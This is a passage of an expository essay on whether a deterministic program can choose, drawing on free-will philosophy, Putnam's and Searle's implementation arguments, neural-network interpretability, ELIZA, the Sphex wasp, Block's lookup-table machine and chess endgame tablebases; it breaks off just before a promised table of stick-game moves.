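# Whether a deterministic program can choose, and how far computers and people are alike

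## The dispute and the ideas it depends on

A chess program takes a position, generates the legal moves, scores the position each one leads to and plays the move with the best score. If it is restarted from the same position with the same settings, it goes through the same steps and plays the same move. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a program chooses its move. Some hold that going through the options and taking the best one is what "choosing" means. Others hold that the code and the position together determine the move, and that talk of options is a figure of speech. Most of the vocabulary in this dispute comes from the debate about free will, but the two are separate, because a person may doubt that a chess program is free and still think that it chooses.

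David McAllester, a professor of artificial intelligence, briefly stated the case that a deterministic program can choose in *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?* (2005), a reply to a question sent to a computer science blog. McAllester compared a person who has two options and has not yet decided with a chess computer that has not yet finished its calculation, and saw no difference. The calculation can end in only one way, but the computer still "could" move a certain pawn if "could" means that the move is legal. One reader objected that a thrown rock would then have free will too. Another asked whether a submarine can swim, hinting that the whole question is about words.

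A few years earlier, in *Do computer games choose?*, Kent Stevens (2002) had asked a web forum whether a computer that plays chess or poker makes decisions, or whether the player merely triggers its responses. Stevens saw some validity in both descriptions but was slightly uncomfortable with the word "choosing". The first person to reply said that the computer has a list of responses and the player activates one. Someone else pointed out that human designers had dictated the logic. A third person thought that the computer does choose, and only lacks the self-awareness to observe itself choosing.

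The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, describes one chess computer in two ways. In the first, it considers every permitted move and picks the one that ranks highest on an objective function, a formula that encodes its goal. In the second, it is a system whose states are board positions, with a fixed rule that takes each position to exactly one next position. Both descriptions give the same moves, so watching the computer play cannot settle whether it chooses. List thinks that some AI systems may well have free will, but prefers the second description for the chess computer, because calling it a choosing agent would credit it with richer capacities than it plausibly has. List also notes that if we need the objective function to state the rule, we may not have got rid of the language of choice at all. This doubt seems fair, because nobody has written out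 a rule for full chess position by position, and programmers get the rule by specifying a search and a way of scoring.

### Programs, functions and determinism

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out on some input. Take a game simpler than chess, in which two players in turn remove one, two or three sticks from a pile, and whoever takes the last stick wins. Three lines are enough to play it without a mistake:

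```
n = number of sticks in the pile
r = remainder when n is divided by 4
output r, or 1 if r is 0
```

With ten sticks in the pile, r is 2, so the program takes two and leaves eight. Whatever the opponent removes on each turn, the program can bring the pile down to four and then to zero.

A machine's state is everything it holds at a given moment that affects what it does next. In this example, the state is the values of n and r and the line the machine has reached. A program is deterministic if each state fixes the next. The starting state and the input then fix every later step and the output. According to Wikipedia's *Deterministic algorithm*, the same input always produces the same output through the same sequence of states.

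The input-output function is the complete pairing of inputs with outputs, whatever process produces it. For the stick program it begins 1→1, 2→2, 3→3, 4→1, 5→1, 6→2. A different program could have the same function but work by trying each removal in turn, following the game to its end against every reply, and outputting a removal that wins, or the smallest one if none does. Both programs would always take two sticks from a pile of ten, but only the second compares removals. When people disagree about whether a program chooses, it helps to ask whether they mean the function or the process behind it.

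Few programs in actual use are purely deterministic. According to Wikipedia, this is usually because a program consults a clock, a stored file or a random value, because several processors write to the same data in an order that varies, or because the hardware fails. Most programs get random numbers from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. A security group at Reliable Software Technologies used this to predict the hands in an online poker program. If the seed counts as part of the starting state, such a program is still deterministic. A physical source of randomness, such as a throw of the dice, does make a program nondeterministic, but it would be odd to think that adding one to the stick program would make it start to choose.

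Philosophers use "determinism" for a much broader claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for incompatibilism* (2003) roughly defines it as the claim that earlier conditions and the laws of nature together determine everything that happens. Given the past and the laws, only one future is possible. A program can be deterministic even if the world is not. As long as the hardware works, the three lines above determine their output even if some physical events happen by chance. In a deterministic world, how the dice land is also determined, just as the program's output is.

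Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist in a deterministic world, and incompatibilism is the view that it cannot. In a recent survey that List cites, almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. Both views concern freedom, so an incompatibilist who denies free will to a deterministic program still needs a further argument to show that it makes no choices.

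### The sceptical argument and its critics

The case against the program, in its usual form, runs like this:

1. The input and the code fix the output.
2. The program only matches patterns, that is, it pairs inputs with outputs according to rules.
3. Choosing requires evaluation of the options, awareness of them, and volition, which means settling on an action for ends that are one's own.
4. So the program does not choose.

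Rainer Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, criticizes the habit of saying that AI systems "act" or "decide". For Rehak, agency implies an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a moment of conscious decision, and ultimately responsibility. Rehak argues that AI systems get their aims from outside and behave deterministically, and that when a chatbot's answers vary, it is because its developers built in randomness. Rehak adds that language models, the programs behind chatbots, recombine strings of characters by statistics, so the meaning of the words cannot matter to them.

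Rehak denies that these systems have internal representations, but a chess program stores the position of every piece on the board, which is a representation in any ordinary sense. List also cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that reliably encode coordinates of place and time. Rehak's other requirements, conscious decision and an intention of one's own, are much harder to dismiss.

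The numbered argument also leaves two steps unstated. First, it assumes that whatever matches patterns does not evaluate, is not aware and has no will, and a critic can contest each of those claims separately. Second, the premise that input and code fix the output does not support the conclusion without another premise. A sceptic might infer from it that the program only matches patterns, but this is a poor inference, because the stick program that plays every line to the end is just as fixed as the one that computes a remainder. Or the sceptic might add that a chooser must have been able to do something else, which is what many people have in mind when they say that a machine cannot choose. But if the world is deterministic and being able to do otherwise requires more than one physically possible future, then people do not choose either, and a sceptic who wants to maintain that they do has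 to say what people have that the program lacks.

Hardly anyone denies that input and code fix the output of a deterministic program. The critics take issue with other steps.

McAllester rejects the claim that the program only matches patterns, arguing that a chess program works out the consequences of its moves. John McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, defend mechanical choice in the same way. This argument applies only to programs that compare options, and McCarthy says that almost all programs do not.

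Compatibilists reject the unstated premise that a chooser must have been able to do otherwise in the sense that determinism rules out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) distinguishes those who think an agent in a deterministic world can still do otherwise from those who think free will never required this ability. List belongs to the first group and looks for the alternatives in a description of the agent rather than in the physics. Incompatibilists reply that a person who controls neither the distant past nor the laws of nature does not control what follows from them (the consequence argument).

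Another premise is that choosing requires awareness. List treats consciousness as neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. On this view, something could have goals, alternatives and control over its actions without experiencing anything. If free choice doesn't require consciousness, it is hard to see why a less demanding kind of choice would. But List reaches this result partly by adopting deliberately thin definitions, and grants that on some philosophical views there is no agency without consciousness, so the argument will not persuade a sceptic who holds such a view.

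Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports a study in which the philosopher Frank Martela examined two agents built on large language models and found that they have goal-directed agency, make genuine choices and control their actions. Rehak would presumably answer that the agents' goals came from outside them. Both can accept that the agents pursue goals, but they disagree about what makes a goal an agent's own.

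### Four senses of "choose"

The people in this dispute mean at least four different things by "choose."

To select is to produce one output where several were available. Programmers routinely use "choose" in this sense. Source Academy's programming textbook *Variations on a Scheme*, for example, sets the task of finding two numbers, one from each of two lists, whose sum is prime. The software that runs the program works by "automatically choosing a possible value" and trying another if the sum isn't prime, and nobody reads this description as a claim about the software's mind.

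To deliberate is to consider alternatives, and their consequences or the reasons for them, before settling on one. The three-line stick program selects without deliberating, since it never represents the removals it does not make. People often select without deliberating too. McCarthy observes that training and practice often replace the comparison of consequences with an automatic reaction. A practised driver, for example, brakes for a child without reviewing the options.

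Philosophers disagree about what it takes to choose freely. List says a free chooser must act on something like beliefs and desires, have alternative courses of action, and have intentions that make the difference to what it does. Some incompatibilists also require the agent to be the ultimate source of the action, so that nothing outside the agent was enough to bring it about. A deterministic program could hardly meet that requirement, since people supply its code and input. A human being in a deterministic world could hardly meet it either.

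Choosing responsibly here means choosing in a way that earns praise or blame. The philosopher Galen Strawson, in Information Philosopher's *Galen Strawson on Free Will*, holds that moral responsibility requires freedom of action but leaves open whether that freedom is enough. List thinks it is not enough. Great apes, for example, plausibly have the capacities that make up free will on List's definition, but they largely lack the moral understanding that responsibility requires.

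A process can select an action without being to blame for it. Suppose an arcade installs the stick program and a customer loses ten dollars to it. With ten sticks in the pile, the program took two when the rules also allowed one or three, so it selected. If the customer thinks the game is unfair, the complaint is against the arcade or the programmer, and it would be silly to blame the program, which is three lines of code. People can also select without being to blame. McCarthy describes a man with schizophrenia who believes that the CIA has planted a radio in his brain, and who kills someone he takes for an agent. He did one of several things he might have done, and may well have thought about it beforehand, but a court would find him not guilty by reason of insanity.

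Much of the disagreement comes from switching between these senses. McAllester begins with a program that works through its moves, which is at most deliberation, and concludes that a determined system can have free will. That conclusion depends on defining freedom as simply having options, and the reader who brought up the thrown rock was objecting to that definition. Rehak makes the opposite switch, including responsibility in the account of agency from the start and then concluding that AI systems do not decide anything. Their lack of responsibility shows only that they do not decide in a way that makes them answerable. In the forum thread, one participant defined choosing as selecting "through decision or preference" and concluded that computers do not do it. Another asked why the selection is not a decision, and got no answer.

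The dispute is only partly about definitions. When Yudkowsky insisted in the discussion under his essay that a deterministic decision is still a choice, a commenter replied that this was a matter of definitions and not of fact. The commenter was partly right, since no discovery about chess programs will settle which of the four senses "choose" really has. But two people who agree to discuss deliberation, for example, and agree whether it has to be conscious, can still be wrong about whether a particular program deliberates. They would have to look at what it computes between the input and the output, and the answer would differ for the two stick programs, even though they always make the same moves.

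## The comparison with a rock rolling downhill

Sceptics often say that a deterministic program doesn't choose any more than a rock rolling downhill does. The two are alike in that their present state and any outside influences together determine what happens next.

Gravity pulls the rock straight down, and the ground pushes back at right angles to the slope. Together they leave a force along the slope, which grows with its steepness. A smooth solid ball that rolls without slipping speeds up at the rate

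a = (5/7) g sin θ

where g is the acceleration of free fall, about 9.8 metres per second squared, and θ is the angle of the slope. On a ten-degree slope the ball gains about 1.2 metres per second every second. A real rock is lumpy, so it bounces and veers, but bumps and friction only add more forces. At each moment the rock's position, speed and spin, together with the shape of the ground, settle where it goes next.

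Suppose the slope splits into two gullies and the rock goes into the left one. If it had come down half a metre further to the right, it would have gone into the right one. That counterfactual is true, but before the rock reaches the fork, nothing in its minerals, mass or shape represents the right-hand gully.

In *Does the brain run algorithms?*, Kayla Ritchie (2010) describes a rock falling from a cliff as a short program: speed up until terminal velocity, then keep that speed until the ground. The rock moves as the program describes, but it can't be following the program, because it has no way to measure or change its speed. A rule can therefore describe how an object moves even if the object doesn't use the rule.

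### Spinoza's stone and James's filings

In a letter to G. H. Schuller, the philosopher Baruch Spinoza used the example of a moving stone to argue against free will. The stone keeps moving after something has pushed it. Spinoza asks us to imagine that the stone can think, and knows that it is trying as hard as it can to keep moving. It would believe that it was completely free and moved only because it wanted to. Spinoza thinks people make the same mistake because they are aware of their desires but not of what caused them. A drunk man, for example, thinks he is freely saying things that he will later wish he had not said.

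Spinoza's stone is a good reason to distrust the feeling of being free, but it has less to do with choosing. Spinoza imagines that the stone can think and try, but it still considers only one course. People, he writes in the same letter, often see the better course and follow the worse when their emotions conflict. The stone could not do this, so a reader can accept everything Spinoza says about freedom and still think that a person torn between two courses is doing something the stone is not.

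In *The Principles of Psychology*, William James (1890) looked to behaviour for the difference between things that choose and things that do not. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never pass around its edge. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet while nothing is in the way, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way. Romeo's end is fixed and his path can vary, whereas the filings' path is fixed and accidents determine whether they arrive. James makes the same contrast between air bubbles, which stay trapped under an upturned jar of water, and a frog, which explores until it finds the rim. He writes that sticks and stones move only when something pushes them, "with no sign of choice".

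Like Romeo, a delivery robot can find a way around an obstacle. Suppose the robot and a rock start at the top of the same hill, with a gate at the bottom and a ledge with a raised rim across the direct line. The rock rolls against the rim and stops. It stays there until frost or a kick dislodges it, even if there is a clear path a few metres to one side. The robot has a route planner, a program that searches a stored map, and the map contains three routes to the gate: 40 metres straight down, 70 metres round to the left and 90 metres round to the right. When the robot's camera detects the ledge, the planner rules out the direct route, compares the other two, and sends the robot left because that route is shorter.

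Stored energy explains how the robot can climb, but not why it goes left. A short Big Think piece compares a bowling ball, which has to keep rolling downhill, with an armadillo that can uncurl and climb a second path, and with a motorized ball under software control that can do the same. According to the piece, the climbers need to store energy and use it both to decide and to act. But a wind-up car also has stored energy, and it would run into the ledge just as the rock does.

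However, getting round an obstacle does not show that something has compared its options. James reports that after the physiologist Goltz removed frogs' cerebral hemispheres, the frogs still often found their way out from under a glass bell. Goltz took this as evidence of intelligence in the rest of the brain, but James left open whether such conclusions were justified. A robot vacuum cleaner that reverses and turns whenever its bumper touches something will usually get out from behind a chair, though it may have no record of the chair or of any route. To find out whether the delivery robot, unlike the vacuum cleaner, compares its options, we have to examine how it works internally.

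### "It only obeys physical law"

The voltage on each of the robot's transistors determines when it switches, and the laws of physics determine how the electric charges move. The sceptic concludes that the planner is just electricity running downhill.

Neurons obey physical law too. A neuron at rest is about 70 millivolts more negative inside than outside. When signals from other cells reduce this difference enough, channels in the membrane open, sodium ions rush in and the neuron fires. The ions follow differences in voltage and concentration much as the rock follows the slope. Ritchie makes the same point about cell membranes. A substance gets through because it is small enough or chemically suited to a channel, not because the membrane judges it. If obeying physical law rules out choosing, then a person deciding where to have lunch does not choose either.

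A sceptic who still thinks that people choose could appeal to something beyond physics, but would need evidence for it. Most people would probably answer that people can choose because of how their neurons are organized. This seems right, but then we also have to ask how the program is organized, and we can't learn that just from knowing that it obeys physical law.

The argument is appealing because it shifts between claims about the parts and claims about the whole. A large arrangement of transistors or neurons may be able to compare options even though no single transistor in the robot compares two routes and no single neuron compares two restaurants.

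### Options that an observer reads into a pebble

A harder objection is that an observer can describe anything as a chooser. An observer could say that a pebble's options are all the directions in which it might move, that it assigns zero value to every option except the one that follows the laws of physics, and that it takes the best option at each moment. This description fits whatever the pebble does. Physicists use something similar. They can find a pebble's path by comparing a quantity called the action across many imaginable paths, because small changes to the actual path make almost no difference to the action. If the pebble's options exist only in the description, why should the robot's options be any more real?

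One reply is that the description of the pebble doesn't help predict its path, because the observer must use physics to find out where the pebble will go before knowing which direction gets the high score. With the robot, an engineer can read the two lengths in its memory and predict that it will go left before it moves. The pebble's path also fits any number of other preferences, such as wanting to be a whale but being unable to become one, and nothing about the pebble favours one of these over another. When physicists compare imaginary paths, the comparison takes place on paper or in their computers, not in the pebble.

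The other reply is that we should look for alternatives inside the object itself. The robot has memory cells for the left and right routes and a circuit that takes both as input, while the pebble has no such parts.

This is the better reply, but the objector can answer that a memory cell contains electric charge, which represents a length in metres only when someone reads it that way. If the engineer may read charges as routes, the objector can ask why the observer may not read the pebble's atoms as routes too.

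### Whether a rock runs every program

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that such a reading is always available, as an objection to the view that having a mind consists in carrying out the right computation. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) sets out his argument step by step. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Suppose one alternates between two states, A and B, and we want to match it to a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in the same total state twice. We can therefore call all its states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A, and all its states in the other three B. The rock has then gone through ABABABA, just as the automaton would. With other labels, it would go through the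 states of any other automaton of this kind. If we called the first minute "considering left", the second "considering right" and the third "settling on left", the rock would count as having deliberated under that reading.

John Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). The wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them matches the structure of WordStar, an early word-processing program. The wall is therefore running WordStar, on the usual definition of computation.

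Chalmers replies that a match with one run is not enough. A thing implements an automaton only if it would go from state A to state B however it had got into A. Putnam's rock goes from A to B only because of what happened to strike it during those seven minutes. In slightly different surroundings, it might have gone into a state with no label. The rule must also hold for states that don't come up during the run. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) illustrates this with a system that someone can match to 3 × 3 = 9 on one occasion. The system is a multiplier only if it would also have given the right answers to other inputs.

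Chalmers then shows that a modified form of Putnam's argument can survive this reply. It supposes that the rock has a clock, a part that reliably ticks through a series of states, and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the sequence reliable, and the other dial settings supply states to match any automaton states that did not occur in the actual run. Such an object implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers concludes that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind, since their states follow a fixed sequence that nothing outside can change.

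Adding inputs helps less than one would expect. Suppose one machine outputs 0 for every number it receives, and another tests whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. They have the same input-output function. Chalmers shows that if the first machine also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it counts as an implementation of the second. This is absurd, because the first machine never tests whether a number is prime.

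Chalmers requires the states to have parts. In his combinatorial-state automaton, the state is a list of separate values, and each new value depends on the old ones according to a rule. A physical system implements the automaton only if a separate region corresponds to each value, and only if the regions would affect one another correctly in every combination. A rock could not meet this condition by accident. Each part of a fake implementation would need a record of all the parts at the previous step, so a system with three parts would triple in size at every step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times its original size. Chalmers admits that such a system is still logically possible, and that the definition needs a further condition to exclude it.

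Not everyone agrees that what would have happened can matter. Mark Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a version of Putnam's argument against Chalmers. Chalmers mentions a puzzle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Blocking an idle connection changes nothing that actually happens in a system, so how could it change the system's conscious experience? This puzzle is serious for theories of consciousness but much less serious for comparing. Suppose someone disables the part of the planner that would answer "right" if the right-hand route were shorter. That part has nothing to do on this run, so the robot still goes left. But the planner would now answer "left" whatever the lengths were, and it would be odd to call that a comparison.

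### Interpretations that do all the work

Another way to answer Putnam and Searle is to ask how much computation the interpretation itself takes. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson imagines someone trying to get chess moves out of a waterfall. Given suitable labels, the water's starting and final states can stand for chess positions and good replies to them. But to use the waterfall, the player needs a procedure that turns a position into a state of the water, and another that turns the final state into a move. Aaronson thinks any such procedure would almost certainly have to work out the move by itself. He conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is another that plays equally well without it, using about as much time and memory. Aaronson concludes that claiming two computations are equivalent is empty if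 the translation between them is powerful enough to solve the problem alone.

Caio Petroncini points out in *caio petroncini's shortform* that engineers decide how to read a processor's voltages before any program runs. They measure the voltage in certain places and count it as 1 if it is above a threshold, and this rule stays the same whatever program runs. Putnam, however, has to know the steps of the computation before he can say what each state of the rock stands for.

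The same problem arises in research on neural networks. To test whether a network uses a particular algorithm, researchers often run it on one input, replace part of its internal state with the values from another input, and check whether the output changes as it would under that algorithm. This tests counterfactuals, much as Chalmers would want. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the translation between them can be. They also tested untrained language models, whose settings were random, on the task of identifying the indirect object of a sentence (the person who receives something). With a sufficiently flexible translation, these models matched the algorithm 100% of the time. As training went on, simpler translations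 were enough for a perfect match.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) allows that even a very contorted translation shows an algorithm at work in a minimal sense, but adds that it may explain very little. A good explanation should help to predict what the system will do with new inputs, and a translation that bears little relation to how the system works is unlikely to do so. The paper describes a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Rotating the space of the network's internal values was enough to find its separate verdicts on the two pairs. It seems fair to demand a similarly simple translation from anyone who claims to have found options in a rock.

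This would not satisfy Searle. He granted that a stricter definition of computation, with causal relations among the states, could probably rule out the claim that the wall runs WordStar. His deeper objection was that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". Charges count as symbols only because somebody treats them as symbols. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) still defend this view and argue that physical facts alone do not determine where a system begins and ends or which of its states to count.

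An observer does have to supply the labels. Take a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. It computes "and" if high means 1, and "or" if high means 0, but the voltages behave the same way under either label. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) makes the general point that an observer provides the description of a causal organization but does not bring the organization into existence by describing it. An engineer must decide to look at the robot's memory and not at its paint, but that decision does not affect what happens to the robot's route when the charge in a memory cell changes.

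### A criterion for options inside a system

These arguments suggest a test that an engineer could apply. A system has options represented inside it if it meets two conditions:

1. It has physical states that represent at least two different actions. The translation from states to actions must be settled in advance, and must be too simple to solve the problem by itself.
2. Altering one of these states, and leaving everything else alone, can change which action the system selects, in the way that a comparison of the actions would predict.

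"Represent" needs a definition strict enough to exclude a rolling rock. Geiger and colleagues use three requirements from earlier work. A state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information in its task, and the state can be wrong. The robot's figure of 70 metres meets all three. It normally matches the length of the left route, and the planner uses it. If a landslide has forced the path into a long detour, the figure is wrong and the robot may take the worse route. A rolling rock fails the third requirement because it has no state that could be wrong about the hill.

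For the robot at the ledge, the second condition gives results like these:

| Alteration before the planner compares routes | Route selected |
|---|---|
| None | Left |
| Stored length of the left route raised from 70 to 100 metres | Right |
| Stored length of the right route lowered from 90 to 60 metres | Right |
| Direct route marked as clear | Straight down |
| Robot painted a different colour | Left |

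Both conditions are necessary. Chipping one side of a rock may send it into the right-hand gully instead of the left, but the chip does not represent a gully. A map of both gullies painted on the rock does represent two paths, at least to someone who can read maps, but redrawing it will not change which way the rock rolls. The robot differs from both rocks because the same states represent the routes and help determine which one it takes.

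Whether a system passes the test doesn't depend on what it is made of. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) denies that a rock computes its trajectory, because the rock has no robust states that correspond to the steps of a computation and no organized way of writing them in or reading them out. The paper contrasts the rock with the billiard-ball computer, a design in which the paths of the balls are arranged so that their collisions carry out logical operations. A ball in a certain place can stand for 1 and its absence for 0. With enough balls, an engineer could in principle build the route planner this way, and it would pass the test even though every part was a rolling object.

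The three-line stick program fails the test, but the one that compares removals passes because it could make a different move if someone changed its evaluation of a removal from "loses" to "wins".

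## Programs that match a situation to a stored response

The three-line stick program maps a situation directly to an action without comparing alternatives when it runs. Programs that work this way, whether by a rule or a table, are stored-response programs, which the computer scientist Gary Drescher calls "situation-action machines". They best fit the sceptic's claim that a program only pairs inputs with outputs. If McCarthy is right that hardly any programs compare options, they are also the most common kind.

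### A thermostat and ELIZA

A digital thermostat set to 20 degrees might repeat these steps every few seconds:

1. Measure the temperature of the room.
2. If it is below 19.5 degrees, switch the heating on.
3. If it is above 20.5 degrees, switch the heating off.
4. Otherwise, leave the heating as it is.

At 18 degrees the condition in step 2 holds, so the heating comes on. At 20 degrees the heating stays on if it was on and off if it was off, so the same temperature can produce two different outputs. The difference comes from one stored fact, whether the heating was already on, and not from a comparison of outcomes. Nothing in the thermostat represents how warm the room would be in an hour with the heating on or off.

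ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in the style of a psychotherapist, has many more rules but works in much the same way. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explains how it can answer the sentence "It seems that you hate me":

1. The program scans the sentence from left to right, looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords, and finds "you".
2. It tries the patterns stored under that keyword. One of them is (0 YOU 0 ME), in which 0 stands for any number of words.
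3. The sentence fits, so the program splits it into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
4. The pattern comes with a rule for building a reply, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), in which 3 stands for the third part of the sentence. The program puts "hate" there and prints "What makes you think I hate you".

The program would treat an invented verb the same way. If the user types "It seems that you blorf me", it outputs "What makes you think I blorf you?" If the sentence has no "me", this pattern doesn't match and the program tries another. The last pattern listed under "you" should be (0 YOU 0), because it matches every sentence that contains "you".

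ELIZA can compare keywords by rank. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block gives the example "My father is afraid of everybody". Both "father" and "everybody" are keywords, but "father" ranks higher, so the user gets a question about the father. The program compares the two words in the input and then builds a single reply. It doesn't build a reply for each keyword and predict how the user would take them.

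The program still impressed people. Block reports that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Weizenbaum thought that users supplied most of the understanding. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and a psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, rather than that the psychiatrist doesn't know what boats are.

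Weizenbaum also expected that anyone who read his explanation would think "I could have written that" and stop calling the program intelligent. But being easy to explain can't be what disqualifies ELIZA from choosing, because the stick program that tries every removal is even easier to explain, and it does compare its options.

### The wasp that inspects her nest

The best-known example of an animal following a stored response is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. She brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags it in. In the usual story, an experimenter moved the cricket a few inches while she was inside. When she came out, she brought it back to the entrance and went in to inspect the burrow again. The experimenter did this forty times, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in.

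Douglas Hofstadter called this quality "sphexishness" and suggested that being conscious means having as much of the opposite quality as possible. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the wasp in his work on free will to express the common fear that people are sphexish too, only less obviously.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its source and found that it leaves out much of the evidence. The naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879, but he also reported that wasps of the same species in another colony soon learned to drag the cricket straight in, one of them after two or three trials. The entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham then tried the experiment on an American species. Their wasp went back to inspect four times, and the fifth time took her prey directly inside.

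The largest test that Keijzer describes is Jane Brockmann's, from 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up searching for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. The repeated visit may also serve a purpose. Some digger wasps use it to turn round, and Brockmann thought it helped keep prey from getting stuck in the nest.

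Keijzer concludes that wasp behaviour is neither completely fixed nor completely variable. The evidence supports him, but it doesn't show whether the wasp compares options. A wasp that stops repeating the inspection could be following a slightly longer rule, such as "after four failures, skip the inspection". A wasp that keeps repeating it might still be comparing options. A chess program that examines millions of positions will play the same move forty times if given the same position forty times. If the wasp keeps no record of her earlier attempts, she is in much the same situation whenever she comes out of the burrow, so she could compare her options each time and still do the same thing.

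According to the University of Exeter, digger wasps can remember the locations of up to nine nests. They feed their young in order of age, change the order if one dies, and can delay feeding those that got more food at the first visit. What a wasp does next therefore depends on the state of several nests, not just on what is in front of her. She has the information needed to compare the nests, although a fixed rule could use it too.

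### Block's table of conversations

ELIZA is easy to expose because its replies soon stop making sense. Block imagined a machine whose replies always make sense. He begins with every sequence of sentences that a typist could type in an hour, which is a finite number because English has a finite number of words. A large team of programmers picks out every sequence that reads as a conversation in which one party's remarks are sensible. To make the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

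In one version, the programmers arrange the conversations as a tree. They store one reply to each possible opening remark, one reply to each remark that could come next, and so on for an hour of conversation. When someone types a remark, the machine follows the matching branch and prints the reply. In another version, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin the same way as the current one, picks one at random, and prints its next sentence. This machine has several replies available, but it does not compare them.

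Nobody could build this machine. Even if the user could make only 1,000 different remarks at each turn, the tree would need a million replies at the second turn and 10<sup>81</sup> at the 27th, more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. So a program that can talk sensibly about anything for an hour almost certainly doesn't look up its replies in a table. But Block needs the machine only as a counterexample to the idea that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The machine would have that capacity, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

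Block's reason is that the programmers did all the thinking. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of them had already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. One objection is that people design every intelligent machine, so the intelligence would always belong to the designers. Block answers that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, just as a child does, however much the parents did to produce it.

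Another objection is that Block has merely redefined "intelligent" by adding a condition about what goes on inside. He replies with a story about a man who plays two grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. His moves are brilliant, but anyone who learns how he does it will stop thinking he is a genius. We already distinguish between good performance and the ability behind it, so Block isn't changing the word's meaning. The story applies equally well to choosing, because the grandmasters chose the moves and the man chose only to copy them.

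Block allows that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds processed information very differently from ours. He claims only that some kinds of processing are not enough for intelligence. He admits that he can't say exactly what his machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness". It is easier to say why the machine doesn't choose, because it never represents two replies and uses a difference between them to settle which one to print.

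### Chess endgames solved in advance

For chess positions with only a few pieces left, programmers really have built complete tables. They use a method called retrograde analysis, which works backwards from checkmate. A computer lists every position that a given set of pieces can form, counting positions with White to move and with Black to move separately. It then labels them by these rules:

1. If the player to move is in checkmate, the position is lost in 0.
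2. If at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, the position is won. Its number is one more than the smallest number among those lost positions.
3. If every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, the position is lost. Its number is one more than the largest number among them.

The computer applies rules 2 and 3 until they produce no new labels. Any position that still has no label is a draw. The numbers count half-moves, that is, single moves by either player. Here are four positions from the ending of king and queen against king, with each square given by its column letter and row number:

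| White king | White queen | Black king | To move | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c6 | b7 | b8 | Black | Lost in 0 |
| c6 | h7 | b8 | White | Won in 1 |
| c6 | h7 | c8 | Black | Lost in 2 |
| c5 | h7 | c8 | White | Won in 3 |

In the second position, White moves the queen to b7 and reaches the checkmate shown in the first. In the third, Black can move only to b8 or d8, and White can checkmate after either move. In the fourth, White moves the king to c6 and reaches the third. A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the computer needs the smaller tables before it can fill in the larger ones.

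The tables grow very quickly as pieces are added. With three pieces, including the kings, there are 368,079 positions. With seven there are about 424 trillion, and the complete table takes up 18.4 terabytes, according to revoof's 2018 announcement, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. In one seven-piece position, the losing side can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before the winning side makes a decisive capture.

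A partial table for eight pieces is also available. According to Lichess' *Op1*, it covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn stand in each other's way, which make up 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that occur in real games. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, syzygy, who programmed the seven-piece format, estimated in May 2026 that a complete eight-piece set would need 1.5 to 2 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes) and did not expect anyone to produce it before the end of 2030.

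Once the table exists, a program can play by looking up positions. On the Lichess server, the program converts the position into an index number, finds the compressed block that contains the entry for that number, and unpacks just enough of the block to read it. The entry gives the result of the position, so to find a move the program looks up the position after each legal move and chooses the move with the best result. If the table stored the best move instead, one lookup would be enough. Either way, the program can play a win hundreds of moves long without calculating beyond its next move.

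### The same moves from different processes

It is easy to make a table like this for the stick game. For piles of up to ten sticks, we run the program that tries every removal once for each size of pile, and write down what it does:

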